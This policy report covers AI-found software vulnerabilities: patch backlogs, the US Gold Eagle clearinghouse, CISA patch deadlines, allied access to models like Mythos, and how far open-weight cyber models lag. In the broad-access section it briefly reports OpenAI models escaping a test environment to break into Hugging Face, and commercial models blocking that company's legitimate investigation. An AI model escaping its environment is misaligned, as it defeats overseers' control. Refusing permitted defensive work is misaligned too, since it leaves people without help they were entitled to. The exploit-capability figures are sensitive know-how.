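By the same date, Anthropic had reported about 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. About 175 of the 530 were unchecked findings that Anthropic passed on because maintainers had asked for raw results, so the 530 are not a subset of the 1,094 confirmed flaws. The severity of those 175 is the model's own estimate. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

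Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many maintainers already had too much work. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) still thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

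Later figures help test the first reason. The table covers flaws of every severity because Anthropic (2026) counts them that way on its dashboard, updated on 2 November. The May numbers for reports and patches come from the same dashboard, quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
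|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, so the shortfall in May was partly due to the time patching takes. But even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Meanwhile, the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled.

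The backlog is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. Maintainers also decide that some real flaws are not worth fixing, for instance when the faulty code is hard for an attacker to reach. They had replied to 3,635 of the reports, or 71 percent.

About five months into Project Glasswing, about 9 percent of the roughly 2,300 flaws that had reached a maintainer had been fixed. The security company VulnCheck calculated a rate of 0.8 percent because it counted all 26,153 of Anthropic's findings, of which 202 had been fixed. No maintainer could have fixed most of those findings, because Anthropic had not yet reported them.

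Checking is still the slowest step before a report goes out. By November the outside firms had examined 6,376 suspected flaws, 17 percent of the total, and confirmed 94 percent of them. Only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws nobody was likely to fix, but Anthropic says many were real flaws that it lacked the capacity to report.

Anthropic has partly answered Schneier's complaint with a public ledger. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of the details. When it reveals the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw is real or serious.

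### Why some maintainers asked for slower reporting

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they could not keep up, and some asked it to send reports more slowly to give them time to design patches. They were already dealing with many poor bug reports that other people had written with AI. High and critical flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. At that rate, a project's only maintainer, fixing one flaw at a time, could patch about six before a 90-day disclosure deadline. If twenty reports arrived on the same day, most of the flaws would still be unpatched at the deadline, and publishing the details then would help attackers.

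Slower reporting is also risky, because other people may find the same flaws. If downloadable models still trail closed ones by the four to seven months that AISI measured, they reached the level of Mythos Preview between August and November.

Extra help for maintainers avoids this trade-off. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort through reports. An organisation that writes its own software has an easier time because the people who find a flaw can also fix it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

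A government agency with its own programmers can use access to a cyber-capable model to fix flaws fairly quickly. But most agencies also depend on thousands of commercial and open-source components that they cannot patch themselves, so they need someone to coordinate with the maintainers.

### Gold Eagle

The US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for this purpose, on 14 July 2026. Its legal basis is section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, and companies take part voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The order told the Treasury Secretary to set it up with AI companies and infrastructure operators. He had to consult the National Cyber Director, the Secretary of War (through the director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (through the director of CISA), according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity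 Clearinghouse*.

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with contributions from CISA and the Department of War, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. At the launch, the administration had not said who would oversee daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In August, CISA said it was helping to run the clearinghouse. One reason for putting the Treasury in charge is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

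Reports enter through VINCE, an online platform that CISA already used to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research organisation, runs the platform. An editor at the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that automated tools and AI analyse and rank the reports, then pass them to the institute's CERT Coordination Center. Analysts there can contact the software's maker and arrange a patch and an announcement.

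If three banks using Mythos each find the same flaw in an open-source library, Gold Eagle should merge their reports, check that the flaw is real and send the maintainer a single report. It should also tell other organisations that somebody has already searched that library. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes an official as saying that engineers from industry and government would then rank the confirmed flaws and work on fixes. Neither the Treasury nor CISA appears to have published the ranking rules, so a company cannot predict how urgently Gold Eagle will treat its report.

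*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure as the intended recipients of confirmed findings. In July, officials were still building a way to distribute findings without leaks. They also planned to look for flaws themselves, using closed models such as Mythos.

Security experts told Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch that they doubted Gold Eagle would do much to coordinate searches. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, said coordination works only on "the people inside the tent", since researchers elsewhere will search whatever they like. She thought stopping government agencies from duplicating each other's searches was a more realistic goal. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, called the concern about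 validation a bit outdated because Mythos users had become better at weeding out false findings. The 94 percent confirmation rate on Anthropic's dashboard supports his view, although somebody still has to judge severity, which the model often got wrong in the May figures.

Gold Eagle could help more with patches. The government knows something about which systems foreign hackers and criminal gangs are attacking, so it can tell maintainers which flaws to fix first and operators which patches to install first. It could also publicise patches that users have written for old versions of software that the maker no longer supports.

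Gold Eagle probably does not have enough people for this. Moussouris said CERT did not have the funding for enough analysts, and without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. If they did, Gold Eagle would add another queue to those already delaying Anthropic's findings.

Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding firm Corridor, saw no need for a new government body, because private companies were doing the job well and Congress had already given the public role to CISA. Private efforts include Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation and Athena from Chainguard. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements such work rather than replacing it, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Lorenc's support is more persuasive because he has a competing project and still thought the government had an important role in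 telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

The White House (2026) announced at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank flaws. Since then, the government does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, how many flaws it has confirmed or how many patches have followed. Moussouris had urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". Anthropic's dashboard shows that such figures can be published without revealing the flaws.

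### Whether companies will trust it

A company that reports an unpatched flaw to Gold Eagle gives the government information that an attacker could use. The Department of War helps run the clearinghouse, and the order gives the NSA's director an advisory role. Both organisations break into foreign networks, so a company could reasonably fear that they would use the flaw before anyone fixed it, or try to delay the fix. The equities process governs whether the government may keep a flaw secret.

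The best reply is that reports go through VINCE to CERT, which has worked with researchers and software makers for decades, rather than straight to the military. A company can also tell the software maker first, as most people who find flaws already do. The maker can then release a patch regardless of what the government prefers, and the flaw soon loses its value for spying. The NSA's knowledge of what foreign hackers are looking for could also improve the ranking.

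This reply is convincing when the maker fixes a flaw within days, but weaker when a patch takes months, because an agency that saw the report on the first day could use the flaw in the meantime. At the launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, and it is not publicly known who in the Department of War or the NSA can read a raw report. A published rule that kept such reports within CERT until a patch was ready would reassure companies more than general promises would.

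Even a company that trusts every agency involved might worry about a break-in. Moussouris called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries", who would otherwise have to attack many software projects one by one.

*The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) relays one lawyer's warning that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. This is awkward because the Treasury's links to the banks were part of the case for putting it in charge. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies had little detail about how the government would protect those that report voluntarily. He wanted the law amended to shield them.

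The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits companies' liability for sharing information about threats and defences, keeps the information confidential and protects them from some regulatory action. But it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and a senior official told The Record that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advised companies to ask their lawyers whether the act covered what they planned to share. If it did not, they might get similar protection from a contract with Gold Eagle.

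### Getting patches installed

After a patch is released, attackers race to exploit the flaw before users install the fix. In November, attackers were exploiting two newly patched flaws in GeoServer, open-source software for publishing map data, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Two GeoServer Flaws as Researchers Warn of Unauthenticated RCE Chains* (2026). The flaws could let them read files or get around permission checks without logging in.

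Security teams also have more patches to install. By May, the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected the number it releases each month to keep growing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned organisations to prepare for a wave of patches.

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 sets federal civilian agencies' deadlines for fixing flaws according to four questions: whether attackers are already using the flaw, which puts it on CISA's public list; whether an outsider can reach the affected system from the internet; whether an attacker could automate the whole attack; and whether a successful attack would give total or only partial control of the system. The table condenses the full set of answers in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

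| Flaw and system | On CISA's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable, automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in | 3 days |
| Reachable, automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days |
| Reachable, not automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in | 14 days |
| Reachable, not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not reachable, automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in | 60 days |
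| Not reachable, automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not reachable, not automatable | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

A flaw that a defender's model has just found will usually start in the right-hand column, since nobody is known to be using it. The agency has three days to fix it if it could give an attacker automated, total control of a public web server, but 60 days if the same flaw is on a server that outsiders cannot reach. Disconnecting a server from the internet can give the agency more time, and Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* confirms that deadlines change when the facts about a flaw change.

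The deadlines may also get shorter as models improve. A flaw counts as automatable if attackers can reliably automate every step from finding a target to breaking in. Cyber-capable models will probably make more flaws automatable, and the deadline for fixing a reachable flaw that gives total control would then drop from 14 days to three.

The check for a break-in matters because a patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, said in March that patches came out an average of seven days after exploits. CISA's guidance gives an agency two hours after a flaw appears on the list to decide whether to check for a break-in. Staff then save evidence from the computer's memory, which a restart would erase, before they install the patch. They should finish a report within 72 hours.

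Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for suppliers to adopt matching rules. Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic", and notes that an agency may struggle to find out whether attacks on a flaw can be automated. It also criticises the guidance for not addressing flaws without a patch, a serious gap because many of the flaws Anthropic has reported have none.

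Three days gives an agency very little time to test a patch on old software, even though an attacker who can build an exploit within minutes could use it well before then. CISA cannot force agencies to comply, and its previous directive on exploited flaws did not penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek.

CISA encourages organisations outside the federal government to follow a similar approach, but a three-day rule would be hard to apply in a plant that has to shut down equipment to patch it. Some industrial equipment is custom-built and cannot be patched at all. Operators need to know what else they can do, such as blocking outside connections or switching off a vulnerable feature until the next planned shutdown. Gold Eagle could send that advice with its reports.

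## How other governments get access

Almost every foreign government except China's depends on American companies for the strongest cyber-capable models, because no developer in its own country builds one. These governments can't order Anthropic or OpenAI to supply a model, so they have to persuade the companies to do so. Even after a company agrees, the US government can cut off foreign users, as it showed in June 2026.

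American officials had some influence before June, too. Anthropic worked with the US government for several weeks before it extended Project Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June. Anthropic did not list the countries, but Business Today's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity models with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) mentions India as one of them. The Japanese government and the US Treasury reached an agreement on Japan's place in the extension.

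| Who has access | Models | Since | Route | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 for Mythos Preview | Voluntary cooperation by developers | Testing |
| UK: nine government organisations | Several frontier models, including Claude | 2026, in a one-month trial | A central government cyber team | Finding flaws in public government code |
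| Five Eyes governments | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Offered in April 2026 | OpenAI's access programme | Defence |
| EU: cybersecurity agency (ENISA) | Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 for Mythos 5 | Talks between Anthropic and the European Commission | Testing |
| Japan: the government and some financial institutions | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | 2 June 2026 for Mythos Preview | Agreement with the US Treasury | Protecting banks and other infrastructure |

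### Britain

No law requires developers to give AISI early access to their models, but they choose to. In return, they get testing from a very experienced government team. AISI's results for Mythos Preview were among the first independent evidence of what the model could do.

British officials have also published measured results from defensive use of AI, which no American state, city or utility appears to have done. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science and technology department. Teams from nine organisations got access to frontier models and built their own tools for searching government code.

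One team passed each code repository through six AI stages, each challenging the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after confirming that a backup protection was in place. A person then checked every line. Another team ran ordinary scanning software first, then used a model to work out how an attacker could combine the flaws.

Together the teams recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. This cost excludes staff time. Some of the findings were already known and blocked by other protections, but others were serious. In one repository behind a key digital service, an outsider could run their own commands on the government's build system by posting a specially written comment. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

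The trial was easy to start because the British government already publishes most of its new source code, so departments could send it to a foreign developer with little extra review. The second phase will include closed code, and departments will have to decide how much of it an American company may see.

### The other Five Eyes countries

Axios reported that OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes governments in April. OpenAI was inviting them to apply for access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, so the briefings are not evidence of how many agencies ended up using the model.

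A notice accompanying Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government of the Canadian province of Alberta has used the publicly available Opus and Sonnet models since 2025 to find and fix flaws in its systems. New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, has concentrated on advice. Its *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* suggests that defenders use AI to check their own code, and points them to the agency's guidance on the risks of models like Mythos Preview.

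### The European Union

After the April announcement, Ireland's cyber agency could only read what Anthropic had published, because the model was "unavailable for independent testing", according to its *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview model*. EU officials had little more access. OpenAI gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, access to a new model while Anthropic was still resisting, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic had just turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

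Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that once its AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed. Under the EU's AI Act, the office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. Developers that refuse access for an evaluation risk a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

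*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, prefers this arrangement to the American one because its legal basis is public, while the US threshold for reviewing a model is classified. But the arrangement probably would not have solved the EU's problem. The law firm CMS questioned whether the EU had any authority over a model that Anthropic had not put on the European market. Even if it did, the power to evaluate a model for risks does not include the right to use it every day to defend hospitals and ministries.

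So the Commission negotiated with Anthropic for access to Mythos, and its officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The US directive came before ENISA had access.

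ENISA finally had Mythos 5 and was testing it on 10 September (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). It was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, but ENISA did not have it. The Commission's new powers had started about five weeks before ENISA got access and may have helped, but a Commission spokesperson credited only "discussions", according to MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

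### Japan

Japanese ministers sought access through the US Treasury as well as the developer. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May. Officials from Japan's three largest banks also met him, and the American side signalled that it would favour giving the banks access to Mythos, according to *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Bessent told Katayama that access would take about two weeks, but it took three.

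In *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), from Japan's Financial Services Agency, Katayama said that the Japanese government and "some" financial institutions had access to Mythos Preview, and that work with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already under way. She would not name the institutions because each had its own contract. She said the government had paid nothing and that Japan had also requested access for other critical sectors.

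Katayama said finance came first because banks move huge sums between Japan and the United States almost instantly, so a break-in at a Japanese bank could quickly become an American problem. This gave Bessent a reason to help Japan that he might not have for a country with fewer financial links to the United States. She also pointed out that outside contractors wrote much of the banks' software and would do much of the testing, so giving access to the banks alone would not be enough.

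Japan had also prepared for the results. In May it set up a group of 36 organisations, including banks and the Bank of Japan, to discuss the threat with input from the US government, according to *Japan’s bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* (Okasaka, 2026).

### What allies lost in June

When the US directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers whose Fable 5 tools stopped working without warning. But the disruption was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days.

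The governments themselves lost less than headlines suggested. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the EU lost its access days after Anthropic offered it, but ENISA had not yet agreed terms, so the EU lost only an offer of access. Japan's agreement was for Mythos Preview, which the directive did not cover.

Their bigger loss was confidence that an agreement with an American developer would last. The order in which access returned made this worse. "Trusted" American firms got Mythos 5 back first, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). When the US government lifted the controls, Anthropic was still working with it on access for Glasswing's international partners.

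Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had his government lobby for an exemption over the first weekend. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. American officials indicated they were more likely to lift the ban for all countries at once, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The EU also sought an exemption (Chandler, *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*, 2026), and a Commission spokesperson warned against discriminatory measures (WireByte, *US Export Order Halts Anthropic AI for Foreign Nationals*, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "wake-up call" about AI's dangers but said the limits were a "bad thing", as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Trump orders Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 offline*.

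Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed no one but said that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He wanted Canada to build its own technology and diversify its suppliers. Adding a second American supplier would not be enough, because the release of GPT-5.6 Sol was also restricted two weeks later.

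European leaders, Trump and the heads of AI companies met at the G7 summit in France a few days after the directive. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusion. There was also talk of a scheme to give "trusted partner" countries access to the most advanced models. Chatham House warned that this would increase fears of a security gap between countries inside the scheme and those outside it.

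In July, members of the European Parliament asked Anthropic how reliable Europe's access to its models was. The company's representative replied that it would keep working with the US government on a predictable framework for customers and governments, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. But Anthropic could not promise to keep serving Europe if the US government told it to stop. Meanwhile, it had promised American agencies more early access to its models, dedicated technical staff and computing power for their tests.

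### The September request and the US case for control

The next dispute arose when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI for testing, although it gave the model to comparable American organisations, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The British government pointed out that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). In late September, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release.

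Some later reports say this request caused Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, but they date the request to late September, weeks after the model came out. Either officials had made their wishes known earlier or Anthropic first decided on its own.

The White House wanted American testers to go first "because they're American companies" (Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026)) and wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). Trump had also objected to "globalist" organisations interfering in the development of American models, according to Коммерсантъ's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

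The argument about securing American systems is the best of these. A new model may find flaws that nobody has patched, and every additional organisation that holds it is another place where someone could steal or misuse it. The White House could also have pointed to AISI's test in July, in which a model attacked a real software project. But this argument justifies only a delay of some weeks, after which allies should get the model too. Sharing it would also benefit America, because British testers may notice something that American ones missed. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

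Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects the restrictions to outlast any single dispute. He argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and so may see foreign institutes that depend on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He calls any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

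The United States gains less by keeping allies out when the capability is easy to get elsewhere. Anthropic tested the technique that had prompted the June directive and found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 did. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the directive kept allied defenders from using Fable 5 for work that a hostile state could do with Kimi K2.7.

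The White House soon reversed its position. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. The reversal removed the American objection but did not oblige any developer to share a model. Narayan was also preparing to announce stricter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches, and the British government planned to use frontier AI to protect its departments.

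### Alternatives to an American model

A government that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers for as long as it likes. Nobody can switch the model off, and the government's code never leaves the building. These models are also catching up. Their lag of four to seven months behind closed models had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

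In December AISI published a comparison of the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on new simulated networks that had basic protections such as antivirus software. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that on one network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That is too few attempts to tell which model is better, but Kimi performed in the same range as a model that the US government had barred foreigners from using six months earlier. A successful attack cost about $42 on average.

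That price is for using Kimi through an online service. A government that won't send its code to such a service has to pay for its own hardware and staff. Several of the strongest open-weight models, including Kimi, are Chinese, so a government that relies on them replaces one foreign supplier with another. However, a Chinese developer cannot take back a model it has already released. Attackers can download the same models as soon as governments can. An earlier version, Kimi K3, readily helped with exploits and attacks in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

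The lag may matter less for defence than for attack. British officials concluded from their hackathons that many models near the frontier scan code about equally well if people set up the work properly. They published no side-by-side figures, but Alberta's use of ordinary public models also suggests that a government can do useful work without the newest one. Kimi K3 was much further behind on building exploits, so a team that needs to prove a flaw is dangerous may still want a stronger model.

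Building a domestic model would give a government the most control but would be by far the most expensive choice. Around the time of the directive, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for what they called Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The British government already had a £500 million fund for domestic developers, less than the $1 billion that OpenAI has promised small defenders in credits alone. Other countries have smaller projects that focus on regional languages, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. Singapore builds its national model on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to RUSI. Even a model trained domestically may depend on foreign chips or cloud services.

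A government could also divide the work between models. For example, a ministry could search its public website's code with Claude and use an open-weight or domestic model for its classified systems. According to another RUSI commentary, most organisations will probably use tools from the leading developers in the short term, but dependence on those developers is a longer-term problem for government, defence and critical infrastructure.

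Many countries will never get a Mythos account or train a model, but they can still benefit when others use one to find and fix software flaws. When Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix Firefox, users in Ireland got the same patches as users in California. Sharing findings requires no vetting of foreign agencies and puts no model at risk of theft. However, the receiving country has little say over which software gets searched or how soon it learns of a flaw. It also gets no help with software that only it uses, such as a filing system written by its national tax office, because no company abroad has a reason to search it.

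## Should many public bodies have access or only a few?

Sharing newly found vulnerabilities protects widely used software, but somebody still has to search systems used by only one organization, such as a county's payroll system or a hospital's booking site. Governments and developers therefore have to decide how many public bodies should run cyber-capable models themselves.

In April 2026 the two leading developers took opposite approaches, as Gold reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*. OpenAI opened its access programme to vetted bodies at every level of government. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview inside Project Glasswing and argued that moving slowly would restrain an arms race with hackers. Anthropic now takes applications, so the disagreement has narrowed. It is now mostly about whether to give the newest models with the fewest safeguards to many vetted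 public bodies (broad access) or to a small selected group (narrow access).

### The case for broad access

Most of the case for broad access rests on the premise that attackers will get cyber-capable models too. OpenAI wrote in its April action plan that "attackers will not wait," and it expects these models to spread around the world whatever American developers do. If so, a county that has to wait for a model will start searching its systems for flaws at about the same time criminals do.

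Public systems are weak at every level. Most federal civilian agencies missed CISA's deadline for securing their cloud services, and by August attackers had hit 30 water systems. A small group of selected organisations can fix the operating system that a county uses, but it won't notice that the county left an old server open to the internet. That server may also give attackers a way into larger systems, because counties exchange data with state agencies.

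A public body without prior approval for access may find that publicly available models refuse its requests in an emergency. In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Aspen Digital (2026), a programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models in its investigation, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The company had to run GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers instead. A city under attack could face the same refusals, and even two days would be a long time to wait for approval.

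Narrow access also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the recipients. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Gold that her company should not be the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". OpenAI has a financial interest in wider access because it earns more when it has more customers. But Glasswing's expansion in June supports her worry, since Anthropic's criteria favoured the suppliers of widely used software over city governments.

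### The case for narrow access

Every organisation that joins a programme adds employees, contractors, laptops and passwords through which an outsider can gain access. The outsider can then use an expert-level model with few safeguards, on an account the developer has marked as trustworthy.

Many public bodies could do little with the model. Aspen Digital wants the government to equip defenders instead of restricting models, but it warns that handing out models without people to check the results delivers "noise without signal". A hospital's only technician could spend a week on a suspected flaw that no outsider can reach, while a flaw that criminals already exploit goes unfixed.

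More searching may also add to the number of unpatched flaws. Aspen Digital cites figures showing that the median time to fix a flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities had risen from 32 days to 43, while over the same period the average gap between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers had fallen below one day. These delays are a good reason not to have a thousand counties search the same open-source library and send their reports to the same volunteers. But a county can correct its own settings without waiting for anyone, so the delays are a poor reason to stop it from checking them. In the British hackathons, the departments fixed every critical weakness they found.

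The case for narrow access is strongest for the first few months. AISI describes the period when closed models are ahead of downloadable ones as time for defenders to prepare. If that time is short, the maintainers of browsers and operating systems can do more with it than thousands of town halls can, because a fix to one browser protects every town that installs the update. AI developers also have limited staff to vet and support users, so at first they may do the most good by working with those maintainers.

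### How soon attackers get similar tools

The case for giving many public bodies access and the case for limiting it to a few both depend on how long the best closed models stay ahead of open-weight ones. An attacker can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where no developer can monitor its use.

CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the leading American models. That estimate combines five fields, including mathematics and natural science, so it does not measure cyber skill specifically. On its one cyber test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored an estimated 32 percent, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, while GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent.

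AISI's July estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber skill. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older, and on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

Later measurements are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro kept pace with Mythos 5 in AISI's tests and became downloadable about five months after Mythos 5 came out. The lag seems shorter outside cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on general tests.

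So OpenAI was right that attackers would soon have similar tools, if "soon" means about half a year. But a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared models on the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench. The leading closed models turned an average of 20 flaws into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

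Closed models have improved since then. AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public only about two months before Astra, never broke in.

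Most public bodies are easier targets than Zero Energy, though, and the models that attackers can already download may be good enough to breach them. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at list prices.

Downloadable models can also exploit the delay before a patch reaches users. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive the updated browser. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, each of which cost about $1,000 to develop and required only one click from the victim.

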